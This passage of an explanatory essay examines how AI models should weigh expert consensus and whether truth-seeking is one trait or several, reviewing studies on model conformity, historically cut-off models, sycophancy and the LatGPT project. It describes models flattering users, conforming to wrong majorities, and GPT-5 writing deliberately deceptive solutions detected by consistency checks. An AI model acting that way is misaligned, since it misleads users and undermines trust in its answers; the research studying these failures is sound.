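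Soviet biologists reached agreement under political pressure. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support, rejected genetics and held that plants could pass on characteristics acquired from their surroundings. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed him, was arrested in 1940 and died in prison. At a meeting of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Several geneticists publicly recanted before the meeting closed, and many others lost their jobs. Lysenko's influence lasted until the mid-1960s.

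Soviet biologists would have endorsed Lysenko in public whether he was right or wrong. Their endorsement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, which under Bayes' rule makes it almost no evidence that he was right. If a model had been trained mostly on Soviet textbooks from 1950, its data would have overwhelmingly supported Lysenko, and it would have needed information about how that agreement came about to weigh it correctly.

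### How often does a consensus fall?

Three cases don't give a failure rate. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan tried to make the point more generally by listing theories that succeeded for a time and that scientists later rejected, including phlogiston, the humours in medicine, and caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat. Some of these theories had impressive successes. Laplace, for example, used the caloric theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low. Laudan was arguing against the claim that success shows a theory to be true, but many philosophers have read his list as grounds for expecting today's theories to be rejected too.

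A list of failures doesn't support that prediction without a count of the successes. Thirty rejected theories out of 40 would be alarming, but 30 out of 4,000 would be unremarkable. Also, parts of rejected theories often survive, as Laplace's corrected formula did.

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, replies that a claim is safe if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. He says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. *Second level evidence for future proof science* explains that he relies on agreement because the direct evidence for a major claim is too vast and specialised for any individual scientist to master.

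The criterion fits the cases so far well. Kelvin never persuaded the geologists, continental drift always had respected defenders, and Lysenko's biology was not an international view. Nearly all astronomers before Copernicus agreed that the Earth stood still, but they were few and had similar educations. The close fit is slightly suspicious, since these episodes were already known when Vickers drew up the criterion.

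His record of no failures is also less conclusive than it sounds. If 100 claims had met the standard and each independently had a 3% chance of being overturned, there would still be about a 5% chance that none would be. Large international communities mostly arose in the past century, so many of the claims have had little time to be overturned.

Measuring agreement is also difficult. Vickers wants an institute that would poll scientists, but the wording of an early survey made its data nearly worthless, according to Coda Story. Some respondents argued that colour is an objective property of grass, while others held that only the reflected light is physical. The high response rate still encouraged Vickers.

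Still, a model could reasonably treat a claim as close to certain if it clearly meets the standard, as does the claim that DNA carries genetic information. The standard gives no guidance on questions where 70% of experts agree, and users need the most help with those.

### Answer keys record what experts already think

Most answer keys for factual questions record consensus. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, is a well-known early example. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and it supports its reference answers with sources such as Wikipedia pages. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models tended to do worst because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

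An answer key like this works where experts are right and the public is wrong. But a 1950 version that asked whether Africa and South America were ever joined would probably have marked "no" as correct, because that was the answer in most reliable sources at the time. Under the Brier score, a model that gave a 40% chance that they had been joined would lose 0.16 on this question, and one that gave no chance would lose nothing. Training would therefore teach the model to predict what experts believe, and disagreeing with them early would lower its reward until the key changed.

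Developers could leave disputed questions out of training, which would avoid penalizing a model for reaching a correct conclusion before experts do but wouldn't reward it either. They could also score a model against what experts later came to believe. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) does something similar for research questions, judging them by what the scientific community went on to do instead of by raters' opinions. Later experts can also be wrong, but a model could at least earn credit for reaching their conclusion first.

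### How models respond to a majority

Language models also defer to each other when several of them discuss a question. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one model answered alongside six simulated participants. In one set-up, the conformity rate of Llama3-70B fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the researchers cut the majority from six to three. A single dissenter didn't always reduce conformity. In another set-up, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six disagreed with the others.

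*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models, each with seven peers, and varied how many of the peers were allies who broke with the wrong answer. These are the shares of cases in which models adopted that answer:

| Allies among the seven peers | Small models (up to 4B weights) | Medium models (7–14B) | Large models (27B or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
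| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The large models conformed less with each additional ally. The smaller ones mostly kept giving the wrong answer until its supporters were close to losing their majority. By contrast, a single ally was enough to stop most human volunteers from conforming in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which asked them to compare the lengths of lines.

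Deferring to a majority can be right. If seven independent peers each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and a model has no view of its own, their unanimous answer is about 94% likely to be right. But teams of AI agents often consist of copies of one model, and a model that only counts votes would trust the copies' agreement as much as that of independent peers.

### Models that have read only old text

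Past scientific disputes could be used to test whether a model dissents from experts in the right cases, but only if the model hasn't already learned how each dispute ended, and current models have. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-weight model five disputes, three historical and two invented, and asked it which of two rival proposals was a reinterpretation of the existing theory, as Einstein's was of Lorentz's. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time when the researchers replaced them. Guessing would score 50%. The model still got relativity right without the names, but its accuracy on quasicrystals, whose existence the chemist Linus Pauling denied, fell from 100% to 50%.

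According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. Researchers have therefore begun training models only on text from before a cutoff date.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one of the largest models trained only on old text, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They suggest testing such models on later inventions and discoveries, and repeat a question from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a formal version of this test. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough, unknown to the system's developers,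 and give the system the knowledge available before it.

Early attempts have mostly failed. Zhang (张, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report based on a feature in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Given observations of the photoelectric effect, it once produced the suggestion that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's light quanta. It didn't develop this further, and most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics books.

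We can learn little from these failures about whether AI can make such discoveries. The models are far weaker than current ones, and they know too little about their own period to show what a good method would have concluded from the evidence available then. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several of them could describe and date historical events. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, was correct on at most 6.2% of events from before its 1913 cutoff, and talkie was correct on 34.5% of those from before 1931.

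Later knowledge also leaks into these models. Talkie picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a series that began before 1913. The library had filed later volumes under the date of the first. Fine-tuning can also introduce later knowledge. Talkie's developers used a modern Claude model to judge its answers, and such a judge could easily reward a model for saying that the continents move. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building their example replies only from words in old documents, plus a few function words.

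General relativity is a harder test than the question of consensus requires. A model with a 1930 cutoff could read both Wegener and his critics, so a researcher could record the probability it gives to continental drift, train it with some method for weighing evidence, and see whether the probability rises. More recent disputes would need models with later cutoffs. *SciTBERT* (2026) shows that a series of models with different cutoffs is feasible. It includes a separate model of scientific text for each year from 2013 to 2025, though these models fill in missing words and don't write arguments.

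*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that such tests are stronger than asking a model to rediscover something it may have read, but that the best evidence would come from open questions, with the model's answer recorded before anyone knows the result.

### When to dissent

A defensible rule is to treat expert agreement as evidence, weigh it by how it came about, and reject the experts' conclusion only when evidence they haven't already considered outweighs it. Suppose consensus claims of a certain kind are right 98% of the time, so the odds in favour of one are 49 to 1. The model should think the experts more likely wrong than right only if the new evidence against the claim has a likelihood ratio above 49. If the ratio is 16, the model should give the dissenting view about a 25% chance. It can tell the user this estimate, along with what most experts think and why.

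The condition about evidence the experts haven't counted matters because a model that rereads the same studies and reaches a different conclusion has usually made a mistake. Marshall had new evidence. Wegener's opponents already knew about his fossils, but their confidence rested on an untested premise about the ocean floor. Ordinary evidence was enough against Lysenko because the agreement behind him carried no weight. xAI instructs Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, which fixes the weight of a whole class of sources in advance, without assessing the evidence in each case.

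Even a model with good judgement will raise many false alarms, since most claims that experts agree on are true. Suppose a model detects 80% of mistaken consensus claims and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would do the following:

| Consensus claims that are wrong | Wrong claims it detects | Right claims it rejects | Share of its dissents that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
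| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 200 in 1,000 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

The same model's dissents would be mostly wrong in chemistry but valuable in a young field where a fifth of the accepted claims are false. For half its dissents in the middle row to be right, the model would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.6%.

A model trained on famous cases from the history of science would learn that dissenters are usually right. Wegener and Marshall are famous because they turned out to be right. René Blondlot, who announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays in 1903, is much less famous, and most of the people whom experts correctly ignored left hardly any record. The training set would need to include failed dissenters in roughly their true proportion, and historians would have to find them.

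## Is truth-seeking one trait or several?

A model that has learned when to disagree with experts may still flatter its users or contradict itself. If good judgment about experts, candor with users and consistency all come from one trait, a developer could train whichever is easiest to measure and expect the others to improve too. If they are separate skills, each needs its own training signal, including the ones nobody can measure yet.

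*Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, the January 2026 project that introduced LatGPT, is the most direct attempt to answer this question. Tianyi Alex Qiu, an Anthropic AI Safety Fellow, wrote it. According to his Foresight Institute profile, he considers helping people seek truth and make moral progress the most important problem of our time. He also led the theoretical work on coherence discussed earlier and co-wrote the re-examination of ICM with Shrivastava, so these sources are not independent.

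### Seven failures

Instead of defining truth-seeking directly, Qiu listed seven ways to fall short of it and looked for a measure of each.

| Failure | What the model does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing confusion | Covers a gap in the concepts with technical detail | AI judge |
| Over-optimising for acceptability | Avoids relevant facts that might offend | AI judge |
| Parroting common wisdom | Applies familiar ideas whether or not they fit | AI judge |
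| Confirmation bias | Reasons its way towards what it already believed | Martingale Score |
| Latent sycophancy | Reasons worse once the user has stated an opinion | Accuracy, and which considerations the model mentions |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Gives answers that don't fit together | Mutual predictability |
| Lack of predictive power | Writes so vaguely that nothing could prove it wrong | Whether its answer helps another model predict facts found on the web |

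*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives an example of over-optimising for acceptability. A user asks a model to design a sport at which men and women would do equally well on average. The design has to start from the physical differences between the sexes, so a model that avoids mentioning them can't help, even though the sport would promote equality.

For the three failures that depend on an AI judge, Qiu compared about a dozen designs and chose one based on debate. After calibration on three human-labelled examples, its scores on difficult conceptual questions correlated with human ratings at 0.595. He compares this with an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, where two panels' scores for the same papers correlated at about 0.58 (the post prints "5.8", but a correlation can't exceed 1). The judge's scores therefore match human ratings about as closely as the two panels'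 scores matched each other, but about two thirds of the variation is still unexplained.

Choosing the best of a dozen judges can also inflate the figure. If 12 worthless judges rated the same 20 answers, the best would have a correlation of nearly 0.4 with human ratings by luck. The post doesn't say whether Qiu tested the chosen judge on new questions.

In the test for latent sycophancy, the user supported a false answer that is easy to argue for but gave no reason. Models then answered less accurately and were less likely to mention opposing points that were sounder but harder to think of. Qiu did not rule out that the models thought of those points without writing them down.

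The post relies on He and colleagues for its claim that stronger confirmation bias predicts worse performance at both forecasting and reviewing papers, but their analysis found that link only in forecasting.

Wen and colleagues applied mutual predictability to yes-or-no questions. Qiu extended it to free text by measuring how well a fixed judge model could predict a model's answer to one question from that model's answers to others. Models with more predictable answers tended to rank higher on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Differences in questions, length and style did not explain this pattern.

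The measure of predictive power failed. Different predictor models disagreed about which answers were useful, and the scores did not correlate with LMArena ratings. Qiu suspects that the predictors were responding to accidental associations between words. The failure matters because a model that gives vague answers could do well on several of the other measures, since vagueness makes contradictions and biased updates hard to detect.

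The accompanying software, TruthSeekingGym, lets other researchers repeat these tests on commercial or open models and add their own measures. It covers forecasting, research analysis and the evaluation of debates. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* describes the software as an early beta and still lists a measure of predictive power, but does not mention that the study's version of that measure failed.

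### Four ways to raise the scores

Changing the system prompt was the easiest way to improve a model's scores. Qiu tested eight models, the largest about 100 times the size of the smallest. Their Brier scores in forecasting (lower is better) ranged from 0.20 to 0.27, compared with 0.15 for a human crowd. Averaged across the models, scores ranged from 0.215 with the best prompt to 0.235 with the worst. That difference of 0.02 is a little under a third of the gap between the best and worst models.

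A second method, bootstrapping, makes answers more consistent without any labels:

1. The model answers a set of questions separately.
2. It then answers one of them again, with all the other questions and answers in its prompt as examples.
3. It repeats this for the other questions, usually over several rounds.

Bootstrapping reduced over-optimising for acceptability, and more rounds seemed to help further. The LatGPT post describes bootstrapping as a way to maximise mutual predictability, but Qiu and colleagues distinguish this from joint probability, the chance of the answers occurring together, which is what bootstrapping favours. Suppose two outlandish answers each have a 1% chance and occur only together, so each predicts the other perfectly. Two sensible answers might have a 60% chance of occurring together and predict each other 80% of the time. Mutual predictability favours the outlandish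 pair, even though the sensible pair has a higher joint probability.

Reasoning coverage is a reward for questions that have no answer key but that people have written about, with mixed success. If a model simply imitates what they wrote, training also penalises it for thinking of anything they missed. Qiu instead listed the considerations in each human text and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned:

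reward = human considerations the model mentions / all considerations in the human text

The model is not penalised for raising new considerations or reaching a different conclusion. Qiu trained a model this way on posts from r/ChangeMyView, old books, and highly cited papers published after the model's training data ended. It improved greatly, even on other subjects and measures, mainly because it learned to use much longer reasoning. It also began to organise its answers like forecasting reports, with explicit probabilities, although the reward did not require this.

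Qiu's impression is that the model became better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at judging them. The reward would explain this, because it doesn't penalise worthless points. If a human text raises ten considerations, an answer that mentions only six of them scores 0.6, while one that mentions nine of them among 200 worthless points scores 0.9. Rewards for factual precision had the opposite flaw, since they favoured answers that said very little. An argument that no human had raised would not change LatGPT's score.

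Where outcomes were available, Qiu used reinforcement learning with the Brier score. This improved both the calibration of the forecasts and their resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.16. Training the model to imitate examples improved its resolution less than reinforcement learning did and made its calibration worse.

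Reasoning coverage should help a model find considerations, and Brier training should help it turn them into a judgement, so Qiu expected them to work well together. But applying coverage training and then Brier training gave a poor result. He concludes that developers should choose between them according to the intended use. One sequence may not be enough to support that conclusion, because the later training could have undone the earlier training. Training on a single reward that included both terms might give a different result.

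### What carried over

Qiu also trained models on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, this left scores on the other measures unchanged or lower, and training on other measures never made forecasts more accurate. Random variation alone would produce roughly this pattern, since about half the scores would rise by chance even if training on one measure had no effect on the others.

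He found significant transfer in only two cases. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced conceptual confusion, and training for accurate forecasts made forecasts more consistent. In both cases, the training and the test covered the same subject.

The rest of the post is a little more encouraging. Brier training on forecasts also reduced over-optimising for acceptability, and coverage training improved performance on other subjects and measures. Each result seems to count as transfer, but the post's list omits both without explanation.

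In another test, Qiu examined whether accuracy in one subject goes with accuracy in another. He tried various system prompts on about ten models and found zero correlation between each prompt's average accuracy at forecasting events and its accuracy at judging academic papers. This fits poorly with his finding that prompt design was the only intervention that worked robustly across different aspects of truth-seeking.

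### How much the results can bear

Qiu describes the study as preliminary, and its design supports that caution. The models he ranked with the AI judge date from before mid-2024. Even the best forecasting model in his comparison did much worse than a human crowd, whereas the best AI systems now roughly match professional forecasters. Newer models also reason for much longer before they answer, and habits that were separate in the older models may be connected in the newer ones.

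LMArena ratings are also a questionable standard for truth-seeking, because they record which answers people like. More capable models probably win more votes and also contradict themselves less, so general ability could explain a link between consistency and ratings. Larger base-model judges produced a closer match with LMArena ratings, while larger judges tuned to follow instructions and please users produced a worse one. This somewhat supports Qiu, because we might expect the opposite if the ratings reflected only pleasing style.

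The samples are also small. In their coherence paper, Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with only eight models from LMArena. With eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

Noise could hide a real connection between forecasting and reviewing papers. If only a third of the variation in each score were real and the rest random, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.2. Each data point in the comparison was also a prompt rather than a model, and changing the prompt affected forecasting accuracy only slightly. The comparison therefore shows that a prompt can help with one task without helping with the other, but it doesn't show whether models that forecast well also review papers well.

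That distinction also applies to the training results. Strong people may tend to have more stamina, because some people are fitter overall, but lifting weights does little for stamina. Similarly, two habits could be correlated across models even if training one doesn't improve the other.

### Evidence from other experiments

Calibration learned in one subject can carry over to others. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems, and their calibration also improved on graduate-level science and trivia. On SimpleQA, whose short factual questions differ more from the training problems, a rival method had a lower calibration error, but CALIBER was better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. These results agree with what Damani and colleagues found when they trained on the Brier score.

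A well-calibrated model doesn't seem more likely to have other truth-seeking habits. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked models 3,000 questions they should have had trouble answering. The questions concerned invented people or things, events after the model's training, or very obscure facts, or asked for a figure missing from a document in the prompt. Across the 14 models in the main analysis, those that declined to answer more often were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate link.

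Two of Şenol and colleagues' scores rise and fall together mostly because of their definitions, so their agreement is no evidence of a common trait. One score is the share of questions on which a model declines or hedges, and the other is the share on which it avoids stating a falsehood outright. A model that holds back on 60 questions out of 100, gets 10 right and states 30 falsehoods scores 0.6 on the first and 0.7 on the second. The difference always equals the share of right answers, which is small on questions this hard.

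DeVilling separates calibration from humility in a different way. A model's internal probabilities can match its accuracy perfectly while its prose sounds certain throughout. Readers never see the probabilities, so they are misled about how much to trust each answer.

Even sycophancy may be several traits. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found directions in models' internal activity that corresponded to excessive agreement, excessive praise and genuine agreement. The directions were distinct in every model family they studied, and they could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without affecting the others. A developer who stopped a model from flattering people might therefore leave it just as ready to agree with their mistakes.

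Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided sycophantic agreement further, into giving in about a fact the model has just corrected and dropping a neutral position to adopt the user's opinion. They trained simple classifiers to recognise one kind from a model's internal activity, then tested them on both kinds. The figures below are the chance that a classifier ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

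| Model | Classifier trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a classifier for sycophancy about either facts or opinions recognised the other kind almost as well, while in Llama it did much worse. Adjusting the models' internal activity showed the same difference between the models. In Llama, separate adjustments for the two kinds reduced sycophancy to 9% for facts and 7% for opinions, compared with 11% and 14% for a single adjustment. These are only two fairly small models, but the results suggest that truth-seeking may be one trait in some models and several in others.

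One experiment does connect two of the habits, honesty and consistency. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A tiny judge model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did, so a measure of consistency exposed the deception. Because GPT-5 had been told to deceive, it is unclear whether the method would catch errors that arise in ordinary use.

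### One virtue or many?

Philosophers have a similar debate about people. Virtue epistemology evaluates thinkers by traits such as open-mindedness, intellectual courage and humility. Linda Zagzebski, in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), argues that these virtues are distinct but all grow out of a desire for knowledge. On that view, someone who cares about the truth has a reason to develop all of them, though they may be better at some than others. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) applies virtue epistemology to AI and treats honesty and truth-seeking as separate virtues. According to the paper, developers are making some progress on honesty, but AI agents do not yet seek out evidence against their own beliefs or revise core beliefs in response to it.

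Psychologists tried to settle the matter for honesty by experiment. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Children who cheated on one test were only slightly more likely to cheat on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of specific habits. Later psychologists replied that a single test is a noisy measure of anyone's character. By the standard formula for combining tests, a child's total over nine such tests would have a correlation of about 0.73 with their total over nine others:

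(9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23) ≈ 0.73

Weak links between single tests are therefore compatible with a fairly stable general tendency, and the same could be true of Qiu's measures.

Qiu favours the view that truth-seeking is a cluster of separate skills. If he is right, developers need several measures for both training and testing, and can't treat progress on one as a sign of progress on the rest. They also have to decide how to combine the measures. A reward that added up six scores would let a model make up for sycophancy by being very consistent, so it may be better to require a minimum on each. Combining methods also doesn't guarantee that one will make up for another's weaknesses. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several predictors, and also tried mixing unsupervised methods with training on easy labelled questions. This sometimes helped, but no combination worked reliably on all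 three of the difficulties they studied.

Alternatively, a common trait may exist that these measures mostly miss. A model trained to bring its Martingale Score closer to zero may learn a habit specific to that test, such as changing its mind less often. Adding more rewards like this would then produce more habits that are just as narrow. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Seth Herd proposes one candidate for the common trait, the skills people use to monitor and manage their own thinking. He argues that models lack these skills and that improving them would reduce errors and sycophancy together. Qiu's coverage training gives this a little support, because learning to reason at greater length helped on several measures at once. But Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning can also make models more confident in facts they have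 invented.

Training a model on one measure at a time can't easily show whether truth-seeking is one trait or several, because it rewards the model for learning the quirks of that measure. A better test would be to train a model on five of the six working measures together, across many subjects, check whether it improves on the sixth, and repeat this with each measure left out in turn. Consistent improvement on the omitted measure would be good evidence of a common trait. It would also give developers some reason to expect improvement on habits that nobody can measure yet.
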